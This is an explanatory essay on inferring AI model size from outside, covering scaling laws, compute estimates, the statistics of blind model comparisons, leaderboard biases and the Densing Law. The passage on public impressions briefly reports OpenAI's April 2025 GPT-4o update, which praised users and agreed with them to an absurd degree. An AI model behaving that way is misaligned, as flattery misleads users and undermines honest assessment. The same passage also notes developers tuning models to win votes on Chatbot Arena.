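# Inferring an AI model's size from outside, and testing the claim that pretraining scaling is exhausted

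## What model scale means and what a scaling law says

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts how it continues. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. They start out random, and training on an enormous amount of text adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good. A model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion. Developers of the leading models have since mostly stopped publishing this number.

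For years, researchers have measured how a model's size relates to how good it is, and they call the formulas they get scaling laws. People rely on this relationship when they guess that a new model they find brilliant must be enormous, or that making models larger has stopped working because a much-awaited release disappointed them. But the formulas use quantities that users never see, and "scale" can mean any of four of them.

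### Four meanings of scale

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it takes up. Its active parameters are the ones it uses to produce one token, and their number determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The two counts are the same in a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, but they differ by a factor of twenty in some newer designs. Training tokens are the amount of text the model processes during training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

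A simple rule ties three of these together. With N for active parameters, D for training tokens and C for training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, got the six by counting operations. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the token, the training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

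DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND rule is rough, partly because it leaves out work that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, reports 5.76 × 10²³. An error of about an eighth hardly matters when outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, and researchers still use the rule. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a technical report on an open model, normally counts operations separately for each architecture but uses 6ND for one comparison across all of them.

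Using the rule to turn a model's size into a compute figure also requires knowing D. The models below are all dense, so N is both the total and the active parameter count.

| Model | N | D | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3's size, with the recommended tokens (hypothetical) | 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 21 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
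| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The hypothetical row uses the 3.7 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues calculated a model of GPT-3's size should have. This model would have the same N as GPT-3 but take twelve times the compute to train. Conversely, Gopher and Chinchilla took nearly the same compute, although Gopher is four times as large.

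C can also be estimated from the hardware. *Estimation*, a guide to how the research institute Epoch AI fills in its database of models, uses the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that took about 2,500 chip-days to train. Multiplying those days by the seconds in a day, the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 0.3 is included because real training runs reach only a fraction of the peak speed. This method doesn't require a parameter count, but someone has to report the chips and the time.

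### The loss formula

Scaling laws predict a model's loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A loss of 2 (in the natural-logarithm units these papers use) means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute separately. Under a power law like these, each doubling of the input cuts the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5% when data was plentiful. The laws included no minimum loss, but the team noted that the trend would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

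Hoffmann and colleagues put in a floor. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people do not always write the most likely word. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Together the two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters and data can remove.

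Increasing N reduces one penalty and increasing D reduces the other, but increasing either too far wastes compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that when N is too small for D, more data "mostly repeats a lesson the model cannot fully represent", and when D is too small for N, the extra parameters stay undertrained. Each fixed C has a best split between N and D. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in about equal proportion, roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase, and their work yielded a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

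In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed that the published constants came from a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their refit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, instead of about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the ratio of 20 holds despite discrepancies of up to 15% in the parameter counts behind it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traced the conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice to differences in method, including their leaving some parameters out of N.

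With the refitted constants the formula becomes L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, and anyone can put the two DeepMind models into it. For Gopher the size penalty comes to about 0.05 and the data penalty to about 0.13. For Chinchilla they are about 0.08 and 0.08. Gopher's parameters were starved of text, in other words, and by cutting the size to a quarter DeepMind gave up 0.03 on one term to gain nearly 0.06 on the other. The predicted losses are 2.00 and 1.97. That looks like nothing, yet on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. (DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the better split may not deserve all the credit.)

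The formula is a curve fitted to measurements, not derived from a theorem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it describes the data of Hoffmann and colleagues well when fitted to all of them, but that its forecasts for larger runs get worse the further their compute exceeds that of the fitted runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that it fits the same data relatively poorly compared with more flexible statistical fits, though these lead to much the same advice on splitting a compute budget. The formula is therefore more reliable for deciding how to divide compute between N and D than for predicting the exact loss of a model far beyond the range of the fit.

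### What else shapes a model

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After this stage alone, a model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then usually uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Post-training changes the parameters' values but normally not their number. People generally use a commercial model only after post-training, so their impression of it reflects both stages, while the loss formula covers only pretraining.

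Many current models also reason at run time by writing out intermediate working before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens of it. Each of those tokens takes about 2N operations, by the same count that gave the six in 6ND. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of working before a 100-token answer therefore does about fifty times the arithmetic of one that just answers. This extra work doesn't count towards C or change N, but it can make the same model seem much cleverer.

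In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so the active count is smaller than the total. The network has many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, instead of one large block that every token passes through, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. Mistral Small 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, has 128 experts and uses 4 per token, with 119 billion total parameters and 6 billion active ones. Only the active count matters for the compute rule. It is less clear which count to use in the loss formula, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models, in which the two counts are equal.

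Overtraining means training a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. That ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. The cost of serving each token rises with the parameter count, so a developer with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio.

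Distillation is another way to get a good small model. The developer trains it to imitate a larger model, using either text the larger model has written or its full list of probabilities for each next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the actual next token alone, so the small model learns more from each token of text. Google trained its open model Gemma 2 9B this way. A distilled model has some of the larger model's ability despite being smaller.

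### What developers disclose in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models but do not release the weights, the files that hold the parameters. They publish prices, benchmark scores and safety evaluations, but usually not total parameters, active parameters, training tokens or training compute.

Outsiders can fill the gap only with rough estimates. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by their margin of error at 90% confidence, which is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The top of a speculative range is therefore nearly a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry and estimated its compute from secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

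Mistral AI says its Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion total parameters and about 49 billion active ones. Gerke's news report on the release, *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, rounds the total to one trillion. Each token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as in a dense model of 49 billion parameters, but the memory has to hold about twenty times as many. *Mistral Large 4*, the company's model page, lists the model as open-weight, and according to Gerke the weights are due from the end of October 2026. Until then, the figures rest on the company's word; afterwards, anyone will be able to download the files and count the parameters.

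A developer can disclose a model's size without disclosing its training data or compute. For Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters, and the weights are public. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on the pretraining data, so N is known but D, and therefore C, is not. For Large 4, Gerke reports that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia GPUs, but compute can't be calculated from the number of chips without the training time.

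### The two inferences

The first guess, "it seems this good, so it is about this large", looks like this when written out:

1. In use, the model seems about as good as certain models of known size.
2. A model that seems that good really is that good.
3. Models that are equally good are about equally large. *(The argument depends on this premise.)*
4. Therefore the model is about as large as they are.

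The loss formula alone doesn't support the claim that equally good models are equally large, because a model with fewer parameters (N) can, within limits, reach the same loss with more training data (D). Post-training, run-time reasoning and distillation further weaken the link between a model's size and its quality.

The second guess, "it seems no better, so scaling is over", runs:

1. The developer pretrained the new model with much more compute than the old one.
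2. In use, the new model seems no better than the old one.
3. If more pretraining compute still improved models, the new one would seem clearly better. *(The argument depends on this premise.)*
4. Therefore more pretraining compute no longer improves models.

The argument depends on whether people would notice a real improvement. Under a power law, even a large multiple of compute lowers loss only modestly, and a person may or may not notice the difference in a week of use. The claim that the new model had much more pretraining compute is often poorly supported as well. When the developer has published nothing, people tend to base the claim on a guess at the model's size, and even the correct size does not determine the compute.

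## How reliable people's impressions of a model's ability are

Both inferences start from how good a model seems to its users. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher and founding member of the company, publicly tested such impressions and got a result he did not expect.

### A blind poll on GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Karpathy, who had used it for a few days before its release, said that "everything is a little bit better", though in ways that were hard to point to (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*).

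He then gave the same five prompts to GPT-4.5 and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o. He posted each pair of answers on X without saying which model wrote which, and asked people to vote. Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* quotes the post, in which he promised to reveal the models after eight hours. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote in the first three rounds as 56%, 43% and 35%.

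Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), he attributed his disagreement with the voters to "high taste", meaning that he noticed subtleties most of them missed. But he had run the prompts himself, so he knew which answers came from the newer and much more expensive model, while the voters compared the answers blind.

OpenAI had published a more favourable result, in which its human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that outcome, but the poll doesn't contradict the result. If GPT-4.5 wins on 57% of prompts, it would still lose on four or more in a set of five about 11% of the time, by chance in which prompts came up.

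Thousands of votes on one pair of answers show which answer people prefer, but not which model is better, because each model might have written a better or worse answer on another try. Karpathy's poll had five prompts, so its sample size for comparing the models was five, however many people voted.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, tried the five pairs too. He reports in *On GPT-4.5* that he agreed with the public on all but one, and that he thought both answers were bad in the three cases where he preferred GPT-4o. He also asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to guess which model had written each answer and which answer the public had preferred. Its guesses were close to random.

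### How many comparisons are enough

Public comparison sites usually express the gap between two models in Elo points, a scale that comes from chess. A gap of d points corresponds to this win rate for the better model:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 30-point gap gives 54.3%, and a 100-point gap gives 64%. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5 correspond to between about 47 and 94 points.

To find out how many blind votes a test needs, its designer first has to choose two error rates. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the models are equal, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. The number of votes is then about

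n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. When p is 0.543, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom about 0.043. Dividing and then squaring gives roughly 1,050 votes. When p is 0.64, the top hardly changes, but the bottom is more than three times as large, so about 100 votes are enough. Halving the gap between p and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

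The next table starts instead from the number of comparisons someone has made. The second column gives the number of wins that would be unlikely (a probability of 5% or less, counting both directions) if the two models were equally good.

| Blind comparisons | Wins needed | Chance of reaching it with a 100-point lead | Chance with a 30-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no score is enough | 0% | 0% |
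| 7 | 7 | 4% | 1% |
| 20 | 15 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| 100 | 61 | 77% | 11% |
| 1,050 | 558 | nearly 100% | 78% |

(The 77% and 78% are slightly below the 80% target because the formula is an approximation and wins come in whole numbers.)

With five comparisons, even a clean sweep is not enough to show that one model is better, because two equal models would produce one about 6% of the time. Karpathy's 4–1 result could easily be due to chance.

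Published first impressions often rest on samples of about this size. Tom's Guide's *I just tested ChatGPT-4.5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 7 prompts* based its verdict on seven prompts. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*, the reviewer showed two poems to three friends in what the article calls a blind test, and two of them agreed with him. In a seven-prompt test, a model with a 100-point lead still loses the majority of rounds 22% of the time, and a model with a 30-point lead does so 41% of the time.

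Detecting a 57% win rate takes about 400 comparisons. Even if GPT-4.5 is as much better than GPT-4o as OpenAI's testers found, someone who used both for a week might notice no difference. The impression that GPT-4.5 is no better therefore doesn't reliably show that scaling is over.

Small samples are enough to show large differences on a particular task, though. If one model solves nine out of ten of a company's scheduling problems and another solves one, the company doesn't need a thousand votes to tell which is better at scheduling. The calculation applies to overall preference between models that are close, and most arguments about new releases are about such models.

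### Developers' sense of their own speed

Many people form their view of a model by working with it rather than by comparing pairs of answers. This gives them much more experience with the model, so one might expect their view to be more accurate.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

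Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

The 95% interval around the 19% runs from 2% to 39% longer, so even its most favourable end is far from what the developers felt. The developers logged their times after each task, and typically recorded their screens as well, so their overall impression conflicted with their own records.

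The trial was small, and AI had little to add because the developers already knew their projects well. Becker and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the tools are useless elsewhere. It also compared working with AI to working without it, not one model to another. Still, experienced developers doing about fifteen familiar tasks each misjudged something as simple as whether AI had made them faster or slower, so a general feeling that this month's model is slightly better than last month's shouldn't carry much weight.

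The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants did other work while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken them. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. But it has no reliable measurement to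 compare with developers' impressions, so nobody can tell from this trial whether the gap between measured and perceived speedup has closed.

In one survey, people's estimates of how much AI helped them depended on how the question was asked. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers what AI tools did for them between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had designed two of the value questions to produce equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Some of the difference between speed and value is real, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important.

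METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the first trial, or they may do different work.

### What sways votes on comparison sites

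Chatbot Arena, a public website, avoids two of the problems above. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The site turns the votes of a great many visitors into a rating for each model.

But people sometimes vote for an answer for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. In August 2024 the site's operators added each answer's length and its counts of headings, lists and bold text to the statistical model behind the ratings. Length had by far the largest effect, with longer answers winning more votes than their models' strength explained. After this adjustment, some small models that had ranked surprisingly high, including GPT-4o mini, fell below most of the leading ones.

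A longer answer may contain more useful information, and this kind of adjustment can't fully separate that from padding. The adjusted ranking is a better guide to what the models can do than the unadjusted one, but it is still imperfect.

Flattery can also improve people's impressions of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users and agreed with them to an absurd degree, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that a new training signal, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, may have contributed to this behavior. The small group of users who tried the update in a comparison test before its release had seemed to like it.

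Developers have an incentive to exploit such preferences. Karpathy, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that AI companies had started to overfit to Chatbot Arena, partly through "explicit use of rankings as training supervision". Post-training alone can teach a model what Arena voters like and raise its rating without adding parameters, so a rise in the ratings is weak evidence that a model is larger.

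*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents another way to gain points. Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of ten scores probably overstates that version's ability. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of ten raised the top score by about 100 points. In an experiment on the real site, submitting several versions gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

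A 100-point gap corresponds to a 64% win rate and takes about 100 votes to detect. Collecting more votes on the published version reduces the effect of luck on its score, but it doesn't correct the score if the developer picked that version because it suited the voters' taste.

### Serving faults that look like a worse model

A user's prompt passes through software that chooses which model will answer, adds instructions to the prompt, sets how long the model may reason and sends the work to one of many servers. A fault in any of these steps can make a model seem worse even if its parameters have not changed.

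GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, is the best-known case. In ChatGPT, the name covered several models, and an automatic switch chose whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered each query. Users began complaining almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who objected to losing the older models they relied on and to having an invisible switch choose the model for them.

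The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the switch had been broken for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had seemed much dumber as a result. Some of the people who concluded that day that GPT-5 was a disappointment had therefore been getting answers from a weaker model than the one they thought they were judging. They were right that the answers were poor. What they couldn't know was how much of this came from the models and how much from the switch. (The fault doesn't explain every complaint, of course. Many users simply preferred GPT-4o's manner, and a working switch would not have changed that.)

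Users also complained in August and early September 2025 that Claude had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of quietly weakening it to save money. In an account published that September, Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and blamed three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected under 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in the software that selects the next token from the model's probabilities.

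The users noticed the decline before Anthropic had identified its cause, and the company admitted that its own evaluations had missed it. But the users were wrong about the cause, according to Anthropic, whose account outsiders can't fully check. Their reports also conflicted because the bugs affected people at different rates. When a request went to the wrong server, later requests from the same user tended to go there too, so one person could repeatedly get bad responses while a colleague noticed nothing.

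A wave of complaints is reasonable evidence that something has happened. Blaming the model itself would require showing that the decline persists after the developer has fixed any faults and also appears when people call a named version of the model directly.

### What experienced testers notice

Anthropic's case is also an argument for taking impressions seriously, because benchmarks cover only what their designers thought to test, and someone who uses a model all day will come across other things. The GPT-4o update is an even clearer example. Before its release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its evaluations and the test with users looked good, but it had no evaluation for flattery, and the testers turned out to be right.

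Expert testers can also point to something measurable. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes found that GPT-4.5 had "deep pockets" of knowledge and was better than its predecessors at easy questions about very obscure topics. Anyone can test this by writing a few hundred such questions and marking the answers.

People also claim, more vaguely, that large models have a recognisable quality called "big model smell". Mowshowitz reported a consensus that GPT-4.5 had a lot of it. One enthusiast described it as being smart, wise and creative in ways that other models were not. Another thought that benchmarks understated the model's ability because they favour particular areas. If the smell were real and depended on parameter count, it would be useful evidence for inferring a model's size from its quality.

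The testers knew they were using GPT-4.5, so none of these reports came from a blind test. They also had good reason to think the model was huge. OpenAI called it "a very large and compute-intensive model", one of its employees said it was probably the largest in the world, and it cost $75 per million input tokens when GPT-4o cost $2.50. The enthusiast who found it smart, wise and creative also got a similar feeling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic hasn't published that model's size, so outsiders can't check whether his feeling was a sign of a large model.

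A sceptic in the same discussion suspected that people were detecting the effects of reinforcement learning, not scale. This is hard to rule out, because models of different sizes usually differ in post-training as well. A proper test would use open models, whose parameter counts are public, and give them the same post-training. Testers would then read unlabelled answers and guess which model was larger. If they did much better than chance over a hundred or more pairs, that would show they could detect size. They would still need to repeat the result with models from other developers before anyone relied on it for a closed model.

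The "high taste" explanation is harder to dismiss. Some people really are better judges of writing than others, and Peter Wildeford, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that many voters can't recognise good writing. The Karpathy poll can't refute that, since it measured only what voters liked. But Mowshowitz points out that the idea of taste can become circular if it just means whatever people with taste prefer. If experts share a real skill, they should agree with each other more often than chance when they don't know which model wrote which answer, and they should mostly make the same choices when they see the same pairs a month later. Karpathy's preference for all five GPT-4.5 answers doesn't meet this standard, because he was one person and knew which model had written each answer.

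The timing of an impression matters as well. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scaling approach, called GPT-4.5 mostly a "nothing burger" on the afternoon of its release. Dominik Lukes first posted that it was not noticeably better on normal prompts. A day later, with presumably the same model, he thought it much better than its reputation, though not strikingly so.

### A fair informal test

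Someone who wants to compare two models without running a formal study can avoid most of these errors with a few precautions.

1. Write at least 50 prompts before seeing any answers, and take them from the work the models will actually have to do. Don't drop a prompt later because the answers were boring.
2. Give both models the same instructions, tools and length limit, and comparable reasoning settings. Call a named version through the developer interface where possible, because a chat app may switch models without saying so.
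3. Start a new conversation for every answer and collect three answers per prompt from each model. Spread them over several days, so that one lucky answer or one bad server doesn't decide the result.
4. Ask a colleague, or write a script, to remove the models' names and shuffle the order of each pair. Show only finished answers, since speed can give a model away. GPT-4.5 took 112 seconds to draw a pelican for Willison.
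5. Decide in advance what counts as better. If a question has a correct answer, check it instead of going by preference. If formatting doesn't matter for the task, convert both answers to plain text, and note how long they are.
6. Count one result per prompt, not one per answer. The model that wins more of the three pairs wins the prompt, and tied prompts drop out. With 50 prompts left, the winner needs at least 33.
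7. If neither model gets that far, record that the test found no difference, which is not the same as finding the models equal. With 50 prompts, a model that wins 64% of them in the long run will still fall short more than half the time.

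## Why two equally good models can differ greatly in size

Even if a far larger version of that test showed that a closed model was exactly as good as an open model with 70 billion parameters, the closed model could still be much smaller or much larger.

### Equal loss at different sizes

The loss formula gives an idea of how wide the range is. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty 0.0752, which together make 0.1567. Any other model whose two penalties add up to 0.1567 has the same predicted loss. (E is the same for every model, so it drops out of the comparison.)

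Now halve Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. The size penalty grows by a factor of 2^0.348, to 0.1037, which leaves 0.0530 for the data penalty. Solving 2085/D^0.366 = 0.0530 gives about 3.6 trillion tokens. That is 2.6 times the text for half the parameters, so by the 6ND rule the smaller model takes about 1.3 times the compute to train. The same steps work for any other size:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to Chinchilla |
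|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 200 billion | 0.64 trillion | 3.2 | 1.3 |

A developer can match Chinchilla's loss with anywhere from 35 to 200 billion parameters while using at most 30% more compute than the minimum needed. The formula sets no upper limit on size, but it does set a lower limit of about 11 billion parameters, where the size penalty alone comes to 0.1567 and no amount of text would make up for it.

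The exact token counts are less reliable than the general pattern. Every row extrapolates beyond the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, which used at most 500 billion tokens, and the 16 trillion in the first row is the least certain figure. The formula also assumes that no text is repeated. The original constants give 2.6 trillion tokens for the 35-billion-parameter model instead of 3.6 trillion, but with either set of constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla can match it.

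The smaller model takes 30% more compute to train, but only half as much to run. The extra training comes to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model saves 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token it processes. The savings offset the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 250,000 tokens per user for a service with ten million users. This is probably one reason leading models shrank for a while after GPT-4.

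### What the formula leaves out

In the calculation above, both models learned from the same kind of text by the same method, but real developers use different text and methods. A developer with cleaner text can reach a given loss with fewer parameters. According to research that Besiroglu and colleagues cite, better text also means that, for a given amount of compute, the best choice is a larger model trained on fewer tokens. An outsider who knew both N and D for a closed model would therefore still not know which constants to put in the formula.

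Post-training further weakens the link between capability and size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called very large, scores 2.09, while o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, scores 2.16 at its high setting. OpenAI has published neither model's size, but o1-mini is presumably much smaller, so judging size from this score would put the two in the wrong order. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which favours o1-mini, and a test of writing or general knowledge would probably put GPT-4.5 ahead.

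A model's score also depends on how long it reasons. On the 2025 version of the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 41 with reasoning off and 50 with it on. An outsider who matched each score to open models of known size could infer two different sizes for the same set of parameters.

Distillation should help small models too, though the evidence on how much is mixed. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared the ability per parameter of several compressed models with that of the larger models they were made from. Only Gemma 2 9B did better than its original. The others, including the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, did worse, perhaps because their developers hadn't trained them for long enough. But this comparison doesn't show whether the small models would have done even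 worse without distillation, which is what matters for guessing size.

### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues call ability per parameter "capability density". They first define a model's effective size, N̂, as the number of parameters that a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. The density ρ is the effective size divided by the actual size:

ρ = N̂ / N

Gemma 2 9B has a density of about 3, which means it scores like a reference model three times its size, with about 27 billion parameters. The first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023, has a density below 0.1.

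Working out a model's effective size takes two fitted curves. For the first, the team trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula with a size penalty and a data penalty to their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Most of these models could only guess at the questions, so the team used stronger models to fit the second, an S-shaped curve that predicts score from loss. To find a new model's effective size, they used the second curve to convert its score to a loss, then used the first to find how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

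They did this for 29 open models on five benchmarks and fitted a line to the highest densities over time. The record density doubled about every 3.3 months. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's summary, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. In one of the paper's examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, matched or beat the four-month-old Mistral 7B with about 35% of the parameters.

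A density that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 11-fold in a year. If that trend holds, two models with the same score, released a year apart, could differ tenfold in size. A benchmark score gives only the effective size N̂. To find the actual size N, one has to divide N̂ by the model's density, which nobody outside the company knows. An effective size of 100 billion could mean 33 billion parameters at Gemma 2 9B's density of about 3, or a trillion at a density of 0.1.

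The release date gives at most an upper bound on a model's density, and so a lower bound on its size, because the law describes only the best density at each time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was one of the strongest open models of its day, but its density was well below the record. The bound applies only to base models (models before post-training), and outsiders can rarely test the base model of a closed system. It also depends on what the benchmark measures, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds no clear gain per parameter in the recall of obscure facts.

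There are good reasons to doubt the 3.3-month doubling time. The largest reference model has 0.83 billion parameters, and the method compares it with models up to nearly 500 times as large. If the reference curve were off by the same factor everywhere, every density would be wrong but the doubling time would still be right, whereas a wrong slope would make both wrong. The team checked that its second curve, which predicts score from loss, worked for two larger models it had held back, but this doesn't test the first curve. The team also trained the reference models on the training text of MiniCPM-3-4B, its own model and one of the densest in the study.

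The fit also has few controls, since the date is its only explanatory variable. Newer models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions or very similar exercises, and the paper acknowledges that this inflates some scores. The R² of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because records never fall, so a rising line usually fits them quite well.

The most serious objection is that the law doesn't hold training compute fixed. Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute much of the rise to more and better data. The first Llama trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. By the refitted loss formula, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density would be 2.9, near the top of the range in the paper, without any better method or cleaner text. It would have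 used fifteen times the training compute of an 8-billion-parameter model that stopped at 1 trillion tokens.

This is a strong objection to reading the law as a measure of technical progress, but it doesn't make quality a better guide to size. An outsider can overestimate a small model's size just as easily whether the model got good through a large quantity of training text or a clever method.

### How fast the methods improve

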